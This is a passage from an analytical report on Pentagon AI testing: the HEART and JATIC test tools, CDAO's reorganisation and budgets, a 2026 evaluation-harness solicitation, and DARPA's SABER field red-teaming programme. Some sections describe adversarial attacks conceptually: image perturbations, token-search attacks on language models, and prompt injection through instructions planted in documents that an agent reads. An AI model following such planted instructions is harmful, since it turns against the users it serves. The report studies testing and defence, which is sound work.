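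DOT&E also wants more full-size, movable copies of enemy air-defence vehicles, with realistic coatings, camouflage and decoys, to test American weapons against those defences. Testers could put printed patches on the same copies and test a target recogniser against them from a moving aircraft, which MITRE's volunteers with phones couldn't do.

### How much the silence shows

If ten programmes had used HEART, and each had a one-in-twenty chance of producing a public document that named it, the chance that no such document would exist would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. If each programme had an even chance, the figure would be about 0.1 per cent. The absence of such documents would be strong evidence that HEART was not used only if testers usually published this kind of detail, and they usually don't.

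The test offices' general statements are a little more helpful, because they describe the state of testing without revealing a system's weaknesses. In January 2025, three years after DARPA released GARD's tools, DOT&E's previous annual report found that weapons testers lacked suitable facilities, tools and expertise for new technologies including AI, according to *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025). Similarly, the Office of Developmental Test, Evaluation and Assessment's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* describes the methods and tools for testing such systems as "still emerging".

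Both statements cover far more than attacks on image models, so they don't rule out regular use of ART somewhere. But they would be surprising if the department had a standard set of AI test tools that most programmes used. Kitware, one of JATIC's contractors, likewise describes different programmes developing their own tools, with limited assurance that they will work together.

CDAO staff have described how separate test teams can each do their job properly and still miss an attack on a model. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that passes two reviews. The penetration testers look for familiar software flaws but never alter the images the model receives. The safety board confirms that the mechanical parts are reliable but doesn't ask whether an adversarial patch could make the robot move dangerously.

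The proposed solution is an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system will do its job without unacceptable risk. Programmes would add an assessment of adversarial attacks where needed. HEART could supply evidence for that assessment, and reviewers would have a reason to ask for it. Jonathan Elliott, who presented JATIC to testers in 2022, contributed to the paper, so people close to the tools were still proposing a process in 2025 that would make them a regular part of testing.

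### CDAO's new place and new name

CDAO reported directly to the deputy secretary of defence until 14 August 2025, when Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg placed it under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls this "an effective demotion". Feinberg said the move was meant to bring research, engineering and deployment closer together, settle who would look after and pay for important AI platforms, and deliver new capabilities faster.

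Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led CDAO's predecessor, thought the move would tell the armed forces that AI was not a priority. Supporters argued that one organisation could now take AI from the laboratory to the battlefield. Shanahan's concern has a precedent in the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the military. DIU once reported to the same under secretary, and senior officials reportedly said this had "impeded its influence". Congress later ordered that DIU's director report directly to the secretary.

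The move could help or hurt JATIC. A less senior office has a harder time persuading the armed services to adopt its software, but a recommendation in its new parent organisation's guidebooks might increase adoption of HEART more than a meeting with the deputy secretary would.

An executive order of September 2025 gave the Department of Defense the secondary title "Department of War". Recent official documents use this title, but only Congress can change the legal name. A second order, in September 2026, told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents and job titles. Under that order, CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office (SIO) on 18 November, according to Soldier Systems Daily's *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Vincent explains that the new term doesn't mark a technical breakthrough and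 that existing AI regulations still apply.

Cameron Stanley, who runs the office, said that its programmes, solicitations and partnerships would continue "uninterrupted". That promise should cover JATIC if it was still running. But the office also removed information from its website. By late November the leadership page listed only Stanley and the principal deputy, Andrew Mapes. Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who was in charge of Maven.

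An outsider who wants to know whether Maven's engineers use HEART would start by asking the programme's director or CDAO's head of testing, but the website no longer names either. The omissions make the question harder to answer, but they are not evidence of how much testing takes place.

### Staff and money for testing

DOT&E staff review plans, watch tests and judge the results, but don't normally run the tests themselves. The 2025 staff cuts therefore affect how closely anyone examines an attack test. A programme that runs one weak attack and reports high robust accuracy can mislead a reviewer who has no time to check the attack's settings.

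Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of rapid military adoption, said halving the office "speaks for itself". She saw it as a sign that the department wanted to adopt AI faster, without the rigorous testing it had required since the 1980s. In its annual report, DOT&E says it will study the department's remaining test workforce to find gaps in expertise, so the study will follow the cuts. It also says measuring the risks of AI-enabled systems requires more people who understand software integration and data analysis.

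Funding in one account is also falling. The Department of War lists $348.7 million for operational test and evaluation in fiscal 2025 and $336.1 million in 2026, but requests $112.4 million for 2027, two-thirds less than in 2026. The account isn't a good measure of DOT&E's own staff, because the office also manages several large joint programmes, and the department may have moved some of that work to other accounts.

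In its October 2026 review of Responsible AI, the department's approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy, GAO found that CDAO had supported this work since 2022 but faced problems with collaboration and its workforce. GAO recommended that CDAO address its staffing needs and define the roles and meeting frequency of the department's forum on Responsible AI. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier GAO recommendations on similar matters.

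GAO's findings are relevant here because CDAO officials told GAO that one job of the Responsible AI Division was to build trust through rigorous testing and monitoring. However, GAO was not auditing JATIC, and its findings don't show how many people work on test tools. Under the department's 2022 plan, CDAO provides central guidance while the services and agencies do most of the work. CDAO can therefore offer HEART to every programme, but it depends on people elsewhere to use it and needs enough staff to train and help them.

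The division's budget is also hard to follow. The CDAO research line that had paid for Responsible AI work held about $13.0 million in fiscal 2024 and $9.3 million in fiscal 2025, but the request for fiscal 2026 was zero, according to HigherGov. The department was consolidating and moving the funding, so outsiders can no longer use that line to track its spending on this work.

### The department's reply: faster decisions

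Mapes gave the department's answer to its critics in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). He said the move under Research and Engineering had made AI more prominent and let CDAO work much faster. CDAO no longer needs to run its own business office, for example, and can focus on delivering software to military users. Its new projects include Ender's Foundry, which aims to speed up simulation and testing with AI.

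These gains are plausible, but most concern delivery. A faster office could put better test tools into programmes sooner, or it could field models before anyone has tested them properly. Mapes's examples don't show which is happening.

The department's January 2026 AI strategy makes this question more urgent. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a Navy officer's paper for the Naval Postgraduate School, reports that the strategy calls for the latest commercial models to be available to the department within 30 days of public release. Getting permission to run new software on a military network routinely takes three to six months. The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive requirements that don't come from statute. The detailed rules on attacking AI models in tests are in a department manual rather than in statute, so in principle the board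 might be able to waive some of them.

A 30-day limit could encourage the use of tools like HEART, because a programme can automate a standard set of attacks and repeat it for every new model. An adaptive attack that a specialist has to design would be much harder to fit in. The likely danger is that programmes run only the automated attacks and treat a pass as proof of robustness.

Courtney believes the department could field systems that work well but are still easy to fool. Performance tests and AI security rules are separate, and the department doesn't require red-teaming as a formal phase of model testing. Courtney wants to make it a compulsory gate and to record the results in a standard document that accompanies the model. If the department adopted this, the next user would at least know which attacks testers had tried.

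The services can't easily use each other's test results at present. Each decides for itself how much evidence is enough, including sample sizes and which attacks to test. Courtney gives the example of an Air Force model that predicts engine faults. If the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, Navy testers wouldn't even have to look at the Air Force's results. A shared tool such as HEART would make their results easier to compare, but the services would also have to agree on data, attack settings and a pass mark. Congress has ordered a department-wide team to write an assessment framework by June 2027.

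### The 2026 request for an evaluation harness

In March 2026, DIU and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates US intelligence agencies, asked companies for an evaluation harness, a system that connects to AI models, runs tests on them and reports the scores. The request gave the Pentagon a chance to build on tools it already owned. The project is called MYSTIC DEPOT, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing*.

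The government wanted to test "any AI system" from any company and to use the same harness in several programmes. It also asked for benchmarks based on government work at the unclassified, secret and top secret levels. Companies had until 24 March to respond.

The request explicitly required the harness to support automated red-teaming, including "the execution of adversarial prompts and attack patterns". Jamison (2026), in *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework*, adds that it should evaluate agents and let people take part in the tests. The request therefore goes well beyond the attacks on image models that JATIC began with.

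Much of the basic design is familiar, however:

| What the government wanted | Closest part of GARD or JATIC | What it would still need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An interface to any AI system | MAITE's model component | Adapters for language models and agents |
| A way to run tests and score them | MAITE's `evaluate` function and metrics | Scoring for written answers and long tasks |
| Automated attacks | HEART and the new Armory | Attacks on text |
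| Simulated network failures | Kitware's imitation of sensor problems | Delays and lost connections |
| Operation on isolated networks | Open-source packages that users can copy | Security approval on each network |
| Expert reviews of workload and usability | CDAO's written frameworks | Software for running the reviews |

DefenseScoop and Jamison mention neither JATIC nor MAITE. The solicitation might mention them, and a company could build its proposal on MAITE without being told to, since the code is open source. But the request looks more like a new start, because the department would probably have advertised compatibility with JATIC if it had thought of JATIC as its standard way to test AI models.

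There could be good reasons for that. Bennet (2022) reported in *DOD Office Launches Software Prototype Challenge for AI Test and Evaluation* that JATIC's first call to industry, in November 2022, asked for software to test object detection and image classification. By 2026 the department's most prominent new projects involved language models and agents. Extending old software to a very different kind of model can take more work than starting again, especially if few people maintain it.

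Still, starting again could bring back the problem that MAITE was supposed to solve, because JATIC's tools will need another set of adapters if the new harness uses its own format. CDAO and DIU now belong to the group of innovation offices that Under Secretary Emil Michael brought together, partly to reduce duplication. Requiring MAITE compatibility would be an easy way to show that the new arrangement works. Jamison's May 2026 article describes the government as still seeking proposals and names no winner.

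GARD's experience with benchmarks is also useful, even if nobody reuses its code. The government wants benchmarks that resist gaming and have fair baselines, which companies would establish with open models. Given GARD's trouble with DIBD, the evaluators should report raw accuracy as well as any comparison with a baseline.

### From images to language models and agents

JATIC's tools remain closely tied to images. Checkmaite, an application for running them together, still deals with image classification and object detection, although its developers have broadened its focus since building it for JATIC, according to OpenTeams' *Checkmaite*.

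The attacks are the hardest part to reuse. PGD depends on tiny changes, such as making a pixel slightly brighter, and text can't be changed that gradually. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and the attacker has to replace one token with another. If the list has 50,000 tokens and the attacker adds 20 to a prompt, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible combinations. A gradient can suggest which replacements to try, but it is reliable only for small changes, so the attacker has to run the model on each candidate to check whether it works.

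An attacker may not need this kind of search. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other text that the model will read. The instructions can be in plain English, and the model may follow them as if they came from its user. Testing for this requires realistic documents and planted instructions, which an image library does not provide.

Scoring also changes, because an image classifier's answer either matches the label or doesn't, whereas a language model's answer can be correct in many wordings or only partly right. Agents are harder still to score because they take many steps. Suppose an agent reads 20 documents during a task, an enemy has planted instructions in all of them, and each has a 2 per cent chance of diverting the agent. A test that scores the documents separately gives a robust accuracy of 98 per cent. If the chances are independent, the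 agent finishes the whole task safely with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent.

Some of the existing software would work well for testing language models. Many of these models also accept images, and a tester with access to the model's gradients can attack the image with PGD, much as with a vision model. Armory's record-keeping and MAITE's separation of data, models and metrics would be useful for any kind of model.

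Access to models may be a bigger obstacle to testing than software. The department launched its generative AI platform, GenAI.mil, with Google's Gemini and planned to add other models. A company that sells access to a commercial model may be unwilling to hand over the model itself. Without it, government testers can run only black-box attacks and will have to rely on the company's word for anything that requires examining the model's internals.

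## SABER: testing fielded systems with a red team

In March 2025, a year after Turek announced that CDAO had some of GARD's tools, DARPA asked companies to help it attack whole vehicles and drones in the field. US Army Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian launched the programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). SABER is closer to real operations than anything in GARD or JATIC.

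### What DARPA thought was missing

DARPA justified SABER on the programme's web page, *SABER*, by claiming that the security risks of battlefield AI in operations "remain largely unknown" and that nobody has practically demonstrated adversarial attacks in operational settings. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a set of slides for prospective bidders, Bastian (2025) was blunter: "Operational AI red-teaming does not exist".

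If so, GARD had given the Department of Defense ways to attack models but little idea of how dangerous such attacks were in the field. GARD could hardly have determined this, since it excluded military systems. But CDAO had also had the tools for a year, and DARPA apparently didn't think anyone had used them to answer the question. These claims come from documents meant to justify a new programme and may leave out classified work, so they are better evidence of what DARPA publicly knew than of what every test office had done.

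Bastian's slides compare AI security with conventional cybersecurity, which the department tests in six phases. AI security had rough counterparts to the first three phases, which end with a search for weaknesses in isolation, where a test with HEART would fit. It had none for the later phases, in which testers attack a working system as an enemy would.

DARPA's 2025 solicitation, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, gives reasons to distrust laboratory results. Researchers often assume that the attacker has the model's weights and can change the model's input directly. An enemy would have to obtain the weights and get the altered object or signal to the sensor in field conditions. DARPA therefore regards laboratory success rates as an upper limit on what the same attacks would achieve in practice.

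Suppose an attack fools a model 90 per cent of the time once it reaches the sensor. If the enemy has a 30 per cent chance of learning enough to design the attack and a 50 per cent chance of getting it into position, the operation succeeds 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 13.5 per cent of the time. A library such as ART can measure only the 90 per cent figure. But an enemy with five independent routes like this has about a 52 per cent chance that at least one works, so a low figure for a single route isn't very reassuring.

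### The red team and its rules

SABER combines physical objects, adversarial AI, cyber intrusion and electronic warfare, which here means using directed energy to interfere with sensors. Bastian said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model". An enemy could also interfere with the surroundings, the sensors, the stored training data or the links between them.

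Every attack must work through the system's AI. The red team may break into a computer to steal a model's weights and use them to design a better attack, but it may not take over a vehicle's steering directly. Without this rule, SABER could become an ordinary cybersecurity exercise, and DARPA would learn little about AI from it.

SABER reverses much of GARD's design. It funds attacks, whereas GARD funded defences and barred its teams from devising new attacks to advance their research. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says the programme "is not interested in defense", although the red team will share its findings with the people whose systems it attacks. GARD's researchers could normally publish their work, but SABER's exercises require at least a SECRET clearance, and DARPA must approve any publication.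 SABER's tools may also have offensive uses, because DARPA accepts proposals for attacking an enemy's AI-enabled drones.

Contractors develop the attacks, and one contractor combines them into a toolkit. Existing DARPA and other government projects supply the vehicles and drones. A government team, which may include national laboratories and research centres, plans the exercises, carries out the attacks with the contractors' help and judges the results. This team has no product to sell, but it has an interest in its own attacks looking effective.

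Bastian hypothesizes that a red team with the latest techniques and tools in all four areas can assess battlefield systems more effectively than a team without them. SABER's schedule allows only a rough test of this. In each exercise, the team begins with existing tools and gets the new ones for later experiments. By then it will have months of experience with the same system, so practice alone could improve its results. A second team with the same practice but only the old tools would separate the two effects, but DARPA's published plan doesn't include one.

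### Two exercises

The programme lasts 24 months, with four months of preparation, two nine-month exercises and two months to prepare the toolkit and lessons for other users. Each exercise contains four experiments, each lasting a week, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months.

| | First exercise | Second exercise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System | Ground vehicle that drives itself over rough terrain | Rotary-wing drone |
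| Likely sensors | Optical, thermal, GPS, lidar and radar | Optical and possibly thermal |
| Red team's aim | Reduce the vehicle's average speed | Make reconnaissance or strike missions fail |
| Planned location | Seattle, Washington | West Point, New York |
| Programme months | 5 to 13 | 14 to 22 |

DARPA wrote in the solicitation that the red team would receive no passwords, model weights or ready-made backdoors in advance. It later told bidders that it would compare several levels of access, from white-box to "hidden-box", which presumably means the attacker can't even query the model. The comparison could show how much of an attack's success depends on knowledge an enemy may not have.

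DARPA wants to assess vehicles and drones that the military could deploy within one to three years, but that are not necessarily in service yet. One bidder assumed in a question that the ground vehicle would come from RACER, a DARPA programme on off-road autonomy, and DARPA did not correct this in its answer. RACER had its own final experiment at Fort Irwin in California, according to DARPA. SABER's first results may therefore concern an advanced research vehicle rather than equipment that a programme office is waiting to accept.

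DARPA also limited SABER to discriminative AI, meaning models that interpret data, for example by recognising objects. Neither SABER nor Manual 5000.101 covers generative models.

### How DARPA measures the red team

GARD's measures rewarded a defence for restoring accuracy. SABER's main measure, AI Red Team Effectiveness (ARTE), rewards an attack for doing a lot of damage quickly and cheaply:

ARTE = 1 / (θₚP + θₜT + θ꜀C)

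P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. T and C are the time and cost of creating and delivering the attack, each scaled to between 0 and 1. The weights θ reflect the importance of each factor and sum to 1. DARPA wants ARTE to exceed its score in the first experiment by 10 per cent in the second, 20 per cent in the third and 40 per cent in the fourth.

Suppose a vehicle averages 20 mph normally and 15 mph under attack, so P = 0.75. If T = 0.6, C = 0.5 and the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, then ARTE = 1 / 0.65, or about 1.54. The red team could meet the 40 per cent goal by slowing the vehicle to about 7.6 mph without changing T or C. It could also leave the vehicle at 15 mph and cut T to 0.2 and C to 0.15, which would raise ARTE to 2.16.

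Both would be progress for a red team, since an enemy can repeat an attack that takes few resources. But only the first result shows that the vehicle is more vulnerable than anyone had thought. An official deciding whether to accept the vehicle would need the speeds themselves. DARPA may also change the weights between exercises, so ARTE scores for the vehicle and the drone might not be comparable.

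Bastian's slides seem to define the drone measure incorrectly. They give P as the mission failure rate divided by the success rate. If the drone normally completes 80 per cent of its missions but only 30 per cent under attack, P is 70 / 80, or 0.875. A useless attack, which leaves failures at 20 per cent, would give 20 / 80, or 0.25, and therefore a better ARTE. The solicitation's definition, which is surely what DARPA intended, gives 30 / 80, or 0.375, for the strong attack and 1 for the useless one.

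### Contracts and progress

DARPA expected to begin in November 2025, but BAE Systems' contract started on 1 February 2026. HigherGov's *HR001126CE030* (2026) records 51 bids and an end date of 31 January 2028. The award is for $3,888,370. According to the official notice in SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), DARPA will reimburse BAE's costs because the research is too uncertain for a fixed price. HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* lists a SABER contract for Lockheed Martin worth up to $4,699,075.

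Kitware (2026) announced a third award in May, worth $4 million over two years. The company leads work on physical-world attacks, with Scientific Systems Company as a partner, and will take part in field tests. Kitware also said it would develop ways to protect systems, although DARPA had told bidders it didn't want defences.

The three contracts total about $12.6 million. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) noted in February that more might follow. The exercises will cost more than the contracts, because the total excludes the government team and other projects supply the vehicles and drones.

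If DARPA counts its 24 months from the start of BAE's contract, the first exercise runs from June 2026 to February 2027, and three of its four experiments should have taken place by the end of November 2026. DARPA does not appear to have published any results, possibly because of secrecy or delay, so both the original claim about unknown risks and Bastian's hypothesis remain publicly unresolved.

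### Red-team exercises compared with library tests

Suppose a programme manager has a drone that finds vehicles and must choose between a week in the field and a test with HEART. The two methods answer different questions:

| | Library test | Red-team exercise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What testers attack | A model and a set of images | The whole system during a mission |
| Attacker's access | Usually direct, through the software | Something the team may have to gain for itself |
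| Number of trials | Hundreds or thousands of images | Probably tens of runs a week |
| Repeatability | High, with the same data, code and settings | Limited by weather, terrain and the team's choices |
| Main costs | Computing and an engineer's time | Vehicles, a test site, equipment, travel and cleared staff |
| Typical result | Robust accuracy or mAP | Speed lost or missions failed |

The exercise is more realistic because it includes everything that might weaken an attack or make up for a model's mistake. If a patch hides an obstacle from the camera, for example, the lidar may still detect it. But an error that hardly affects a model's score may make a cautious vehicle stop repeatedly. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue for testing both individual models and whole systems, because tests of individual models miss problems that arise between models,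 users and their surroundings.

The exercise's main weakness is its small number of trials. ExecutiveGov reports that an earlier RACER experiment produced just over 55 autonomous runs in three weeks with a dozen vehicles. At that pace, a week of testing would give about 18 runs. Suppose a drone completes eight of nine missions normally and five of nine under attack. If the attack had no effect, a random split of the five failures would still put at least four in the attacked group about one time in seven.

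A pass is no more conclusive, because even if all nine attacked missions succeed, the true failure rate under that attack could still be as high as 28 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Testing several attacks in the same week would leave even fewer runs for each. By comparison, a library test on 1,000 images has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

Repeatability depends partly on planning. Sinha, Grimes and Lucassen (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, recommend borrowing cyber red teams' formal rules of engagement and their experience of building tools for repeatable tests. DARPA told bidders that it cared a great deal about new and varied attacks but that repeatability would "be important, too". A skilled team that changes its approach after each run imitates an enemy better, but testers comparing two contractors' drones would want at least some attacks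 to stay the same.

Red-team results are a better basis for a fielding decision than library tests because officials can relate missions lost to the system's purpose. Officials still need to decide beforehand how many losses are acceptable, and at what level of enemy access. Library tests suit earlier decisions, such as whether to retrain a model before paying for a range test. They can also help a red team choose which attacks to use in the field.

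When an attack succeeds, the official may not be able to order a simple repair. Sinha and colleagues point out that AI systems often contain bugs that nobody can patch. The official may then have to choose between adding a sensor, restricting where the system operates and accepting the risk.

### The toolkit and who will inherit it

No public SABER document shows that the programme uses or extends ART, Armory or HEART. ART appears in Bastian's slides only as the source of a picture, beside the claim that "no adequate techniques and tools exist" for operational AI red-teaming. That claim is about operational work, and ART may still be useful for designing the digital part of an attack. DARPA's contractors could be using ART without any announcement, because the first experiment in each exercise relies on existing tools and DARPA asked them to survey what was available.

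Kitware is the clearest link with the earlier work, since it also built software for JATIC. SABER may benefit from that experience even if it uses none of the code.

DARPA wants the toolkit to outlast SABER and work on many kinds of system. Bastian eventually wants an AI agent to examine information about a system and recommend which attacks to try, so that a red team doesn't have to choose them at random. Red teams and test sites are harder to hand over than the toolkit. According to Bastian's slides, in March 2025 no organisation in the department had proper guidelines for certifying AI red teams, and no test site allowed them to combine physical, digital and cyber attacks.

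SABER's intended recipients are DOT&E, US Cyber Command and the Threat Systems Management Office, part of the Army organisation that provides simulation and test equipment. SIGNAL Media also lists the National Security Agency among SABER's partners. CDAO, which received GARD's tools, is not on DARPA's list, though DARPA said the list was incomplete. DOT&E would be an especially useful recipient because of its role in operational testing, but the 2025 staff cuts leave it fewer people to adopt a new method.
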